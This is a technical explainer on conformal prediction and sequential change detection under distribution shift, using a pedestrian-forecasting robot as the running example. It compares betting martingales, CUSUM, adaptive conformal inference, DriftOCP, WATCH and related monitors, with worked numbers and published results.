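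The inequality doesn't require the steps to be independent, but it does require the probability of a miss to be at most 10% at every step, given everything that has happened before. Split conformal prediction doesn't promise this, because its 90% is an average over calibration sets. With 19 calibration walks, about 42% of the possible radii have a true miss rate above 10% in unchanged weather. If such a robot raises an alarm, it is right about the miss rate although nothing has shifted. (Dependence between successive steps causes further trouble in deployment.)

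The choice of 0.5 also affects which shifts the monitor can detect. With multipliers of 5 and 0.556, the wealth grows in the long run only if the miss rate is above about 27%. If the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance that this monitor ever raises an alarm is below one in ten. A bet on a rate of 0.2, with multipliers of 2 and 0.889, would detect the same change in about 16 seconds. The best bet is on the true rate, which is unknown. One solution is to divide the initial wealth among several bets and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total is still a fair bet, and with ten equal parts it is never less than a tenth of what the best of the ten bets would have earned alone.

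### Late changes

The wealth also shrinks while the discs work as intended. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, its logarithm falls by 0.37 per step on average. After a dry minute it is around 10^(−96), so when the rain comes, the wealth takes about 78 seconds to reach 1,000 instead of two or three. After a dry hour, it takes about 76 minutes.

Other bets have this problem too. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, give an example in which the bet matches the new distribution exactly, but the delay is still at least about 9% as long as the period before the change. Timans and colleagues also find that their monitor's worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of that period.

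The usual remedy is to restart the betting. Two classical schemes do this:

- **CUSUM**, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, tops the wealth up to 1 whenever it falls below 1.
- **Shiryaev–Roberts** adds one new unit of wealth at every step, so that a fresh bet begins at every possible time of change.

In either scheme, the robot enters the rain with wealth of roughly 1 or more, however long the dry spell was. But Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms over the robot's lifetime, because both schemes keep adding to the monitor's wealth. A lucky streak will eventually carry the wealth over any threshold.

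The guarantee that replaces it is a lower bound on the average run length, the expected number of steps before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The Shiryaev–Roberts monitor receives one unit per step and bets it at fair odds, so its expected wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of steps up to the alarm. Its wealth at the alarm is at least the threshold, so the average run length is also at least the threshold. CUSUM with the same threshold never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts, so the same bound applies.

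With a threshold of 1,000, this guarantees an average of only 100 seconds between false alarms. For an average of at least one day, the robot needs a threshold of 864,000. The higher threshold delays detection by only about 23 steps, because the wealth grows exponentially once the rain begins. It takes about 47 steps to grow from 1 to 864,000, compared with about 24 to reach 1,000.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the restarted schemes they study can't average one day before a false alarm by combining many early alarms with a few very long runs. The probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m divided by the threshold. For the robot, this bound is about 4% in the first hour and roughly 1 in 8,600 during a ten-second crossing.

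An engineer has to choose between limiting the probability of any false alarm over a monitor's lifetime and setting a finite average run length. The two are incompatible because a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A lifetime limit makes sense when a single false alarm is unacceptable. A robot that can stop on the pavement and ask for help can probably tolerate one a day.

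In 2024, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo generalised the restarting schemes to e-detectors. An e-detector is a non-negative process whose expected value, at any moment the user might decide to stop, is at most the expected number of steps up to then. The Shiryaev–Roberts calculation used this property, so every e-detector has the same guarantee on average run length. The fresh bets can be of almost any kind, as long as each is fair from the step at which it starts.

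### Conformal test martingales

A count of misses records only whether the pedestrian was outside the disc. If errors grow from 2 cm to 6 cm but the pedestrian stays inside the disc, the count does not change, although the growth may be an early sign of trouble. Conformal p-values preserve more information about the size of the errors.

In the version that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe for a fixed set of n calibration scores, the p-value of a new score is

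(1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1).

With the 19 dry-weather errors, a new error of 8.8 cm has a p-value of 2/20 = 0.1, because only one calibration error is as large. An error of 5.2 cm has a p-value of 5/20 = 0.25. If the new score is exchangeable with the old ones, the probability of a p-value of t or less is at most t. But these p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration walks.

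A monitor avoids this dependence by computing each p-value from the score's rank among all the scores so far, including itself, with ties broken at random. Vladimir Vovk, who has developed conformal testing with colleagues since 2003, showed that for exchangeable data these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The monitor can therefore bet that they are not uniform. A bet is fair if its payoff is non-negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and the wealth accumulated from these bets is a conformal test martingale.

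A payoff of 5 for p-values up to 0.1 and 0.556 for larger ones gives the same bet on misses as before, except that the disc is now recalibrated at each step. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use a smoother payoff in their simulations, 0.15 × p^(−0.85). It multiplies the wealth by 53 for a p-value of 0.001 and by 0.27 for a p-value of 0.5, so one very large error counts for more than several moderate ones.

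In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues proposed conformal versions of CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and the lifetime test based on Ville's inequality. The alarms are meant to inform the decision whether to retrain the predictor. As long as the data look exchangeable, there is no evidence that the old training data have become unrepresentative, whereas an alarm is a reason to retrain. According to Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, Vovk and colleagues also observed that the lifetime test becomes less efficient the longer it runs, which is the problem of the shrinking wealth.

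Ranking against all past scores also has a drawback, because each wet-weather error joins the list with which the monitor compares later errors. If the robot has walked in the dry for only half a minute, wet errors soon make up most of the list and stop looking unusual. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a general limit of this kind. For a change at any fixed time, no detector with a lifetime limit on false alarms is guaranteed to detect every possible change, however long it runs. If the rain starts after T steps, only the first T observations differ from those of a walk that was wet throughout, so collecting more data in the rain doesn't help tell the two cases apart.

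### Any change, or a harmful one

If a heatwave makes people walk more slowly, the robot's prediction errors shrink. The data are no longer exchangeable, so a test for any change may stop the robot even though its discs miss less often than promised, while a test of the miss rate would let it continue.

The broader test, however, can use any score computed from the data, including one that describes only the camera image, so it can work before or without knowing where the pedestrian went. It can also warn of a change that has not yet pushed the miss rate above its limit. Whether it is preferable depends on the guarantee required. Any departure from exchangeability undermines the proof behind split conformal prediction, but a user who cares only about the share of misses has no reason to stop for a change that lowers it.

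Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a test for harmful changes in 2022. According to Timans and colleagues, it monitors the running risk, which is the average expected loss from the start to the present, and tries to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. This average rises slowly if losses were low at first. If the robot's miss rate is 5% for an hour and then jumps to 40%, the running average stays below 10% for another ten minutes.

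Timans and colleagues therefore test the expected loss at each step instead. Let z(t) be a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and let ε be the highest acceptable expected loss. Each step multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(t) × (z(t) − ε),

where the stake λ(t) may depend only on earlier outcomes and must be at least 0 and below 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 4.44, this gives the multipliers of 5 and 0.556. The method makes no assumption about how the data change or how successive steps depend on one another. Its false-alarm guarantee is Ville's inequality, and it holds as long as the expected loss, given the past, is never above ε.

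They calculate the stake from the mean and variance of past losses. If the mean is at or below ε, the stake is zero, so the wealth stays constant instead of shrinking. If the recent miss rate is 40%, the stake is about 0.91, and the wealth is multiplied by 1.82 after a miss and 0.91 after a hit. This is more cautious than the fixed bet, but the stake can become positive at any miss rate above ε. In most of their tests, they compute the mean and variance over a sliding window so that old losses don't keep the stake low.

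They tested the monitor on three tasks, with a limit of 10% on both the expected loss and the probability of a false alarm. An alarm therefore required a wealth of only 10. In the first task, an image classifier had to recognise pictures of a kind absent from its training data, and the share of such pictures rose in steps. The second used satellite images of buildings and land use. They trained the classifier on the first 11 years of a 16-year collection, and the test stream covered the last five at 365 steps per year. The third used data on the slow decay of a ship's gas turbine. For comparison, they ran a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the average loss in the window exceeds 10%.

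Each task had many possible decision thresholds, and Timans and colleagues monitored all of them in 50 trials. The table gives results for one observation per step, with average delays in steps.

| Task and window length | Delay, simple average | Settings where the simple average had over 10% false alarms | Delay, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images, 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images, 365 steps | 137 | 3% | 239 |
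| Ship's turbine, 50 steps | 146 | 9% | 394 |

The betting monitor raised no false alarms in any of these trials, which is better than the 10% limit but suggests that the guarantee is conservative and delays detection. On the satellite images, 239 steps correspond to almost eight months. The simple average detected changes sooner, partly because it raised alarms so readily. Two other monitors with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee were slower than the betting monitor on all three tasks.

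When Timans and colleagues averaged 50 observations at every step instead of using one, the delay on the satellite images fell from 239 steps to 52, but the total number of observations needed increased.

Timans and colleagues also point out that the betting monitor is closely related to the adaptive approach. The rule of Feldman and colleagues adds up the differences between loss and limit and uses the total to resize the prediction sets. The betting monitor combines the same differences by multiplication and uses the result to decide whether to raise an alarm. So a robot that already runs an adaptive rule has all the data it needs for a betting monitor.

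### How fast a valid detector can be

Until recently, the theory of conformal test martingales dealt mainly with false alarms, and researchers used simulations to judge how quickly the methods detect a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas derive the shortest possible detection delay and construct a method that attains it in the limit. They assume independent observations that follow one distribution up to step T and another afterwards, both unknown.

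The best possible delay depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old, which is the average growth per step in the logarithm of the wealth under the best possible bet. Call it D. To guarantee an average run length of at least γ, a detector needs about

ln(γ)/D

steps after the change. With a lifetime limit on false alarms, it needs about ln(T)/D. These are statements about the limit of large γ and late changes, and the lower bound for average run length also requires that early false alarms be rare.

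The ln(T) term arises because a monitor under a lifetime limit must divide a total wealth of 1 among all the steps at which a new bet might begin. The bet that starts at step T can receive only a little less than 1/T, so it must multiply its stake by roughly T before it counts as evidence.

The formula also shows how much information is lost by counting only misses. Suppose the robot's errors along a line are normally distributed and the rain doubles their standard deviation. D is then 0.33 for a bet on hits and misses alone and 0.81 for a bet on the size of the error. With an average run length of one day, the shortest delay is about 41 steps for the first bet and 17 for the second. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing the data to a score can never increase D, and leaves it unchanged only if the score preserves the ratio of the new probability density to the old.

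Since nobody knows that ratio in advance, their method estimates it. It has three components:

1. It starts a fresh bet at every step, as Shiryaev–Roberts does, and combines the bets with weights. If the weights add up to at most 1, there is a lifetime limit on false alarms. If every weight is 1, there is a guarantee on average run length.
2. It divides the data into short blocks and makes a histogram of the ranks in each block. In the next block it reorders the ranks so that those which have recently been common come last. This doesn't affect the false-alarm guarantee, because the reordering depends only on earlier ranks.
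3. It spreads each fresh bet over a growing list of payoffs that all favour high ranks.

Each bet has to start afresh, with its wealth spread over the list in the original proportions. Vovk's versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts instead divide the current value of a single martingale by its earlier values. If that martingale is a mixture of several bets, the bet that would profit from the change may have lost nearly all its share of the wealth before the change occurs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example with two bets in which the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the average run length, rather than its logarithm. They give a similar example with a single bet, but it is a less convincing criticism of CUSUM because the bet is on high ranks and the change moves the ranks towards the middle.

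The simulations compared a plain martingale with a restarted one that used the same payoff, in 50 runs for each time of change. The mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 moved from 0 to 1.2, and the lifetime limit on false alarms was 5%. When the change came after 2,000 observations, the restarted version detected it in every run, with a median delay of 34.5 observations, while the plain one never detected it within 10,000 further observations. When the change came after 250 observations, the restarted version detected it in 28% of the runs, which is consistent with the problem of the filling list.

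These simulations support restarting, but they use a fixed score and payoff instead of learned ones, so they don't test the optimal method. For a change after 2,000 observations, the limiting formula gives a detection delay of 10.6 observations, about a third of the median delay in the simulation.

The optimality also matters little for systems of realistic size. The published schedule gives the histogram only one bin, which leaves nothing to reorder, until the logarithm of the average run length reaches 256, a run length of about 10^111 steps. (For the version with a lifetime limit, the number of observations has to become that large.) In practice the method would therefore bet on the ordinary ranks, always in the direction of larger scores, and would be badly suited to other kinds of change. The algorithm as written also updates every payoff of every past bet at each step. After an hour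 at ten steps per second, each step would require 648 million updates. The restarting schemes with a single fixed payoff need only one multiplication per step and are the more useful part of the work for a robot.

### Monitoring a whole model

Many control systems rely on more than a miss rate. For example, a planner may use a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Probabilities estimated from finite data are slightly wrong, so testing their exact values would be pointless. Robust models instead allow a range of probabilities, and the monitor tests whether the true ones lie within it.

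Kurečka and colleagues call a bet fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows. In their running example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips the other way. One fair bet on a move to the right multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Under the model, its expected payoff reaches at most 0.995, at a success probability of 0.85. If an unmodelled wind raises that probability to 0.95, the expected payoff is 1.065, and the wealth tends to grow.

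The same wind lowers the success probability of leftward moves to 0.55. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, its overall success rate is 75%, the middle of the allowed range. A monitor that ignored direction could fail to detect that the model is wrong about every move. The robot has a similar problem if its discs miss children far more often than adults while the overall miss rate stays on target.

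Kurečka and colleagues therefore treat the choice of features, the information on which the bets depend, as central to the design. They argue that some earlier monitors need many visits to the same state to gather enough evidence because they estimate every transition probability separately, while others can miss errors like the one caused by the wind because they reduce each prediction to one fixed score. Their own monitor spreads its wealth over many ways of weighting the features, so evidence from similar situations accumulates even if no state occurs twice. They prove that, in the long run, it gathers evidence at least as fast as any single fixed weighting.

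They also prove that betting is sufficient for this task. If the allowed probabilities after each history form a convex polytope, as intervals do, then for every monitor with a valid lifetime limit on false alarms, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that never raises its alarm later than the original. This isn't true of statistical tests in general. In experiments with 925 monitoring problems from 23 environments, they report shorter detection times than existing monitors and, with informative features, far fewer undetected errors in the model.

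### The time before a true alarm

All these guarantees limit false alarms, meaning alarms raised while the claim under test is true. Timans and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee does not cover the case where the risk has risen above its limit. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies Ville's inequality and has an infinite average run length, but it is useless when a shift occurs because it cannot detect it.

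What happens between a harmful change and the alarm depends on the size of the change, the monitor's bets, and what the system does in the meantime. With CUSUM and an average run length of at least one day, the robot would spend about five seconds in the rain using discs that miss four times in ten. Detection-delay theory can estimate this delay if someone specifies the change in advance, but it does not bound the number of misses for an arbitrary change, or the probability that the robot hits somebody before it stops.

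## The case for combining detection with adaptation

ACI starts to enlarge the discs at the first miss, so it avoids the five-second wait for an alarm. However, it never stops the robot, even if the forecaster has become useless. ACI determines how large the disc has to be now, while a monitor tests whether the data still resemble those from the engineers' dry-weather tests. Using both would let the robot adapt as the light fades but stop when pedestrians behave in a way that no change of radius can accommodate.

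*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining detection with adaptation, using the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the hospital begins to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, an alarm would only waste the staff's time. But if a new microbe makes children severely ill, the model's predictions for children will be wrong and it must be retrained. The paper argues for a monitor that adapts to the first change, raises an alarm at the second, and helps identify the cause.

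### How adaptation can hide the evidence

The obvious objection is that ACI removes the evidence a betting monitor needs. The monitor counts misses, and ACI enlarges the discs until the miss rate is back to 10%.

With a large step size, this can disable the monitor completely. Suppose the monitor uses the earlier bet, with its multipliers of 5 and 0.556 and its alarm at 1,000, and ACI starts at a level of 0.1 with γ = 0.05. Each miss lowers the level by 0.045, so three misses in a row bring it below zero and make the disc infinite. The wealth is then 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Each further miss requires about nine hits to raise the level again, and nine hits and a miss together multiply the wealth by 0.025. The wealth therefore never exceeds 125, so the monitor can't raise an alarm on any data.

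With γ = 0.005, ACI reacts more slowly and allows up to 23 misses in a row, if there are enough calibration walks. A sudden failure then triggers the alarm at the fifth miss, but a gradual one may not trigger it. Suppose the rain sets in over a minute, lowering the level that gives 10% misses from 0.1 to 0.02. ACI lags slightly behind, and the miss rate rises to only about 13%, while this bet makes money only above 27%.

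The evidence is now in the working level. By the formula behind the long-run guarantee, a fall in the level from 0.1 to 0.02 at γ = 0.005 means there have been 16 more misses than expected. The level also stays low for as long as the rain lasts, whereas the miss rate returns to normal. In dry weather, the level varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.015 if the calibration is accurate, so a fall to 0.02 would be a clear signal. An engineer would have to set the alarm threshold by simulation, because Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the level directly.

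The level stops being informative if the robot keeps renewing its calibration data. Once wet-weather errors have replaced the dry-weather ones, a level of 0.1 is correct again, and the only sign of the shift is that the radius is 14 cm instead of 7. The radius is harder to interpret than the level, because a good score can make it vary for harmless reasons, such as the pedestrian's speed.

The safest choice is to monitor the raw errors. The robot can rank each new error against data that ACI doesn't touch, or count how often the pedestrian would have been outside a 7 cm disc that the planner no longer uses. ACI changes only the disc in use, so the monitor's false-alarm guarantees hold under the same assumptions as before. Retraining the forecaster, however, shrinks the errors themselves, so the monitor then needs a frozen copy of the old forecaster. The objection therefore rules out only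 monitors that count the misses of sets that are adapting at the same time.

### Keeping the disc fixed between alarms

DriftOCP (Liang et al.) avoids the problem by keeping the threshold fixed most of the time.

1. Divide the run into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on, and keep the radius constant within each round.
2. After every step, look back to each earlier step of the current round. Take the number of hits since then, subtract 90% of the number of steps, ignore the sign, and divide by the square root of the number of steps.
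3. If any of these values exceeds a threshold σ, declare a drift and start again with a round of three steps, keeping the old radius for those three.
4. If a round ends without an alarm, choose the next radius so that it would have given as close as possible to 10% misses in the round just finished.

The second step, a scan statistic, checks the counts from every starting point because opposite errors can cancel. If the discs are too large for one minute and too small for the next, the count over both minutes may look perfect even though the count over the second minute alone is off.

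With σ = 4, the value in the experiments, an alarm requires something like 20 misses in a row. If the discs begin to miss four times in ten, the alarm usually comes within 18 seconds. Recovery is then fast but imprecise. The robot keeps the old radius for three more steps, then uses the largest of the three new errors as its radius for nine steps, and on average a quarter of those nine steps are misses. The average falls to about one in five in the next round and one in seven in the round after that.

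Liang and colleagues judge the method by its regret, their name for the summed gaps in training-conditional coverage. A radius estimated from m errors typically has a coverage error of about 1/√m. Over a period of L steps without a change, such errors add up to something of the order of √L. If N changes divide T steps into N + 1 equal periods, the total is

(N + 1) × √(T/(N + 1)) = √((N + 1)T).

They prove that, for N changes in T steps, the regret of DriftOCP is at most of order √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors, even though the user doesn't specify the number of changes or their dates. They also prove that, in the worst case, no rule that chooses its thresholds from past scores can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The average gap per step is therefore of order √((N + 1)/T), so a run with twice as many periods must be twice as long to reach the same accuracy. For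 gradual drift, they prove similar upper and lower bounds, with the total movement of the score distribution in place of N.

The upper bound requires a much less sensitive detector than the one they tested. In the theorem, σ is 24√(ln 4τ), where τ is the step at which the current round began. After a dry hour, σ is about 82. If the discs then start to miss 40% of the time, the statistic needs roughly 75,000 steps to reach σ, but only about 52,600 steps remain in the round. The detector would raise no alarm, and the robot would use the old discs for 88 minutes, until the routine recalibration at the end of the round.

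In the main experiment, a random forest trained on 500 examples made 10,000 predictions with a 90% target. The standard deviation of the noise started at 0.5 and rose to 2.0 at step 4,000 and 3.5 at step 7,000. Other runs had a steadily moving mean, slowly growing noise, or no shift. Liang and colleagues compared DriftOCP with five versions of quantile tracking, which they call ACI: three with fixed step sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and two with decaying step sizes. They plot the regret without giving totals. In the plots, no single step size was best in every setting, and DriftOCP did about as well as the best step size in each.

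The update rule explains the pattern. If we ignore the forest's own errors, the correct threshold jumps from about 0.8 to 3.3 at step 4,000. Quantile tracking needs about 250 excess misses to make that jump with a step size of 0.01, 25 with 0.1, and 5 with 0.5. But at 0.5, each miss moves the threshold by 0.45, more than half its correct value in the quiet period, so the intervals keep changing size even when the data haven't shifted. DriftOCP should raise its alarm after about 48 steps and 28 excess misses, and in quiet periods its threshold changes only between rounds.

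DriftOCP loses ACI's guarantee for arbitrary data. DriftOCP's theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the scores come from a model trained on separate data. Under those assumptions, its long-run coverage is also correct. Without them, an adversary that produces ever larger errors could make every finite disc miss, whereas ACI would output infinite discs. Successive steps of a walk are not independent, and one pedestrian who swerves for two seconds could cause the 20 misses that look like a drift.

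A second version of the method also retrains the forecaster during the run. Its bound further requires that replacing one of m training examples change any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. Liang and colleagues verify this condition for several simpler learning methods, but say it may fail or be hard to check in other cases, including deep learning.

An alarm in DriftOCP only restarts the calibration, though an engineer could also use it to stop the robot. The absence of an alarm would not show that conditions still match those of the original tests. Each round takes its radius from the round before, so a slow enough drift can double the disc's size without ever triggering an alarm.

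### Absorbing a change in the inputs

WATCH, a monitor by Prinster and colleagues, is designed to ignore certain changes. It runs two conformal test martingales. One uses only the inputs (the robot's camera images), and the other uses the prediction errors. When the input martingale passes a set threshold, WATCH freezes the calibration data and trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weights the calibration scores accordingly.

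Suppose that 17 of the 19 calibration walks were by adults and that the two largest errors, 7.0 and 9.5 cm, came from children. Outside the school, children have become nine times as common relative to adults. A child now produces an error of 6.5 cm. Without weights, the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15, and a series of such values would soon look suspicious. If each child counts nine times, the total weight is 17 + 18 + 9 = 44, and the errors of at least 6.5 cm, including the new one, have a weight of 27. The p-value is then an unremarkable 0.61, and the same weights also enlarge the disc.

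The error martingale then tests whether the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and the estimated ratios are correct, which is a narrower claim than exchangeability. If the martingale still grows, the relation has changed, the ratios are wrong, or both. WATCH attributes the alarm to an extreme change in the inputs if the input martingale has also reacted, and otherwise to a change in the relation. If both changes happened together, WATCH would attribute the alarm only to the inputs.

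Both kinds of false-alarm guarantee, the lifetime limit and the bound on average run length, hold in this form only if the estimated ratios are exactly right, which they never are. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. They also had to correct the general theorem, whose first four versions omitted the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Their main test satisfies this condition under its own assumptions, but successive positions in one walk don't, because the next position depends mostly on the latest one.

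In an experiment with medical spending data, the population changed after 500 of 3,000 test cases, which made prediction easier. An ordinary conformal test martingale raised an alarm even though its coverage had risen above 90%. WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed its intervals while keeping coverage on target. In another test, with brightness changes to photographs, WATCH raised no alarm under mild or moderate corruption, but it did when the corruption was severe and affected 70% of the images. Those results are averages of only five runs.

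Over 200 runs, Prinster and colleagues compared how long three methods took to detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. One of the three was Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the miss rate, and all had a 1% limit on false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Test of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 steps | 115 steps | 537 steps |
| Bicycle hire | 190 steps | 192 steps | 603 steps |
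| Superconductors | 173 steps | 170 steps | 803 steps |

With a limit on average run length instead, the advantage over the miss-rate method was much smaller, and there was none on the bicycle data. WATCH is an ordinary martingale until the inputs change, so it doesn't adapt when only the relation changes. The near-equality of the first two columns therefore doesn't show that adaptation leaves detection speed unaffected. The table has no results for how quickly WATCH would detect a change of relation while already adapting to another change.

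### When reweighting fails

The weights depend on some overlap between old and new inputs, and a system that adapts without checking the weights can fail unnoticed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found this with classifiers that screen users' prompts to a language model. Correct labels seldom arrive quickly, so the system can neither run ACI nor count misses. Instead, the monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 outputs with a fixed sample from before deployment, so later adaptation can't mask a shift.

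Leong tested the monitor in 800 runs, with four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds for each combination. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 steps. The task was fairly easy, because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. The high detection rate doesn't show that the monitor would detect a loss of accuracy. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the threshold on that traffic.

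After an alarm, the system reweights its calibration data much as WATCH does. This had no effect for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimates the ratios works on the classifiers' internal representations, which have so many dimensions that it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old prompt a ratio near zero. The software raised all these ratios to the same minimum, so the calibration data ended up with equal weights. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions increased coverage by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, but Leong measured this on only one kind of shift.

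The more completely the inputs have changed, the easier the change is to detect and the harder it is to correct by reweighting. WATCH has a safeguard against this, because if its weights became equal, its error martingale would become an ordinary one again and react to any lasting change in the errors. Leong's system has no second test. Its alarm threshold comes from 50 simulated streams and guarantees no limit on false alarms over a long deployment, and its coverage after an alarm can only be established empirically. Leong also evaluated detection and adaptation separately, so there is no result for the two working together.

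### Adapting the alarm itself

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) question whether a monitor should look for shifts at all. In one simulation, they changed the mass of a pole that a controller had been trained to balance on a cart. The controller still performed well on average, although its inputs no longer resembled the training data, so an alarm would have been pointless. Their monitor instead predicts violations of a safety rule and uses ACI to determine how much to trust the prediction.

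At each step, a neural network forecasts the vehicle's path over the next five steps. The monitor then computes a margin, the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. ACI bounds how much the forecast may overstate the margin, with a target miss rate of 10%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted margin is below this bound. When a shift makes the forecasts worse, the bound grows and the alarm becomes more sensitive. Adaptation thus strengthens the signal here instead of hiding it, but it also causes more false alarms. To limit these, Lin and colleagues train additional forecasters on the cases with large errors and choose among them during the run.

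The monitor was tested in two simulations. In the first, a small racing car drove in a corridor with a distance sensor that lost five of its 21 rays or became noisy. In the second, a race car that had trained with one other vehicle encountered up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The warning time is at most five steps.

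| Setting | Measure | Forecast alone | Split conformal | ACI | ACI with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | Recall | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Warning (steps) | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Noisy sensor | Recall | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Warning (steps) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| | Precision | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
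| Up to five vehicles | Recall | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Warning (steps) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| | Precision | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

ACI raised recall by six or seven percentage points over split conformal prediction with the noisy sensor and the extra vehicles, but lowered precision by 18 and 13 points, respectively. With the missing rays, ACI didn't improve recall, and nearly all of the gain came from retraining. The combined system predicted at least 94% of violations in all three settings, but between a fifth and two fifths of its alarms were false.

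ACI's long-run guarantee still holds, but there is no limit on false alarms. The theorem concerns the current forecast and the current bound, but the true margin becomes known only five steps later, so the published algorithm updates its level by comparing a forecast from five steps ago with the current bound. A correct average for that comparison doesn't ensure a correct average for the forecasts that trigger alarms.

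Even without this gap, the guarantee would be weak for a single run. If the monitor raises no alarm, every violation is a miss of the bound, so the fraction of the T steps that are followed by a violation can be as high as 0.1 + 21/T. In a corridor run of 200 steps, that allows 41 steps to be followed by a violation that was not predicted. A single collision accounts for about five of them, so the guarantee would still hold if every run ended in a collision without warning.

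## How long a burst of failures each method allows

The useless rule that issues either the whole pavement or the empty set can also put all its misses in a row. If it issues the whole pavement for the first 54 minutes of an hour and the empty set for the last six, the robot has exactly 90% coverage but misses for six consecutive minutes. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, call this approach "cheating".

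Liang and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can have a regret of at least αT over T steps. Here the gap between coverage and target is 0.1 on nine tenths of the steps and 0.9 on the last tenth, so the regret is 0.18T, or 6,480 for the hour. Gui and colleagues quote a bound under which split conformal prediction that adds each outcome to its calibration data has a regret of at most about 200 over the same hour on independent data. Regret therefore distinguishes this rule from split conformal prediction, but it doesn't measure bursts, meaning many misses within a short stretch of steps. Because it is a sum, it is the same whether the 3,600 empty sets come one at a time or all together. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the longest run of misses in an hour would usually be four or five.

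Bastani and colleagues address this with a method that groups steps by the threshold in use and aims for 90% coverage within each group, not only on average over all steps. This rules out the recipe, because its infinite discs would form a group with 100% coverage. The user can also name kinds of input, such as children, and the method aims for 90% coverage within each. Coverage in a group of n steps may still have an error of order 1/√n, which allows an excess of order √n misses, and these could all come in a row.

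### The limit in ACI's own arithmetic

ACI can't miss for six minutes, because each miss changes the next set. The proof of the long-run guarantee also works for any stretch of n steps within a run. If the working level is a at the start of the stretch, then

misses − αn ≤ (a + γ)/γ.

The left-hand side is the number of excess misses, those beyond the share the user accepts. With a = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is at most 21, the limit given earlier. If every step is a miss, the excess is 0.9n, so n is at most 23. The robot can therefore miss for 2.3 seconds before its disc becomes infinite. With only 19 calibration walks, the disc becomes infinite once the level falls below 0.05, which takes 12 misses in a row.

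An infinite disc leaves the planner without a path, so in practice ACI ends a long burst by halting the robot, much as an alarm would. The halt lasts only about a second. With 999 calibration walks, nine hits are enough to make the disc finite again, and the robot sets off before anyone has looked at the cause.

Such bursts can also recur. After 23 misses the level is −0.0035, and 207 hits bring it back to 0.1, when another burst can begin. Since 23 misses in 230 steps is exactly 10%, the robot could have a 2.3-second burst every 23 seconds indefinitely without breaking the long-run guarantee.

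The limit is much looser if the stretch begins at a high level. For example, suppose a pedestrian waits at a red light for three minutes. The forecast is almost perfect and every step is a hit. The 1,800 hits raise the level from 0.1 to 1, while the disc shrinks from 7.0 cm to 0.8 cm. When the pedestrian walks off, the errors return to their usual dry-weather size. Bringing the level back down to 0.1 takes 0.9/0.005 = 180 excess misses, and on average about 80 of the first 100 steps after the wait are misses. The long-run guarantee allows this because ACI had 180 misses too few during the wait, so the miss rate over the wait and the walk together is on target.

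In the worst case, when the level starts at 1 and the errors exceed every finite disc, ACI misses 223 times in a row, or for 22 seconds. Whatever the starting level, a stretch of n steps can contain at most αn + (1 + 2γ)/γ misses, which is 0.1n + 202 for the robot. This limit does not rule out a miss at every step in stretches shorter than about 22 seconds.

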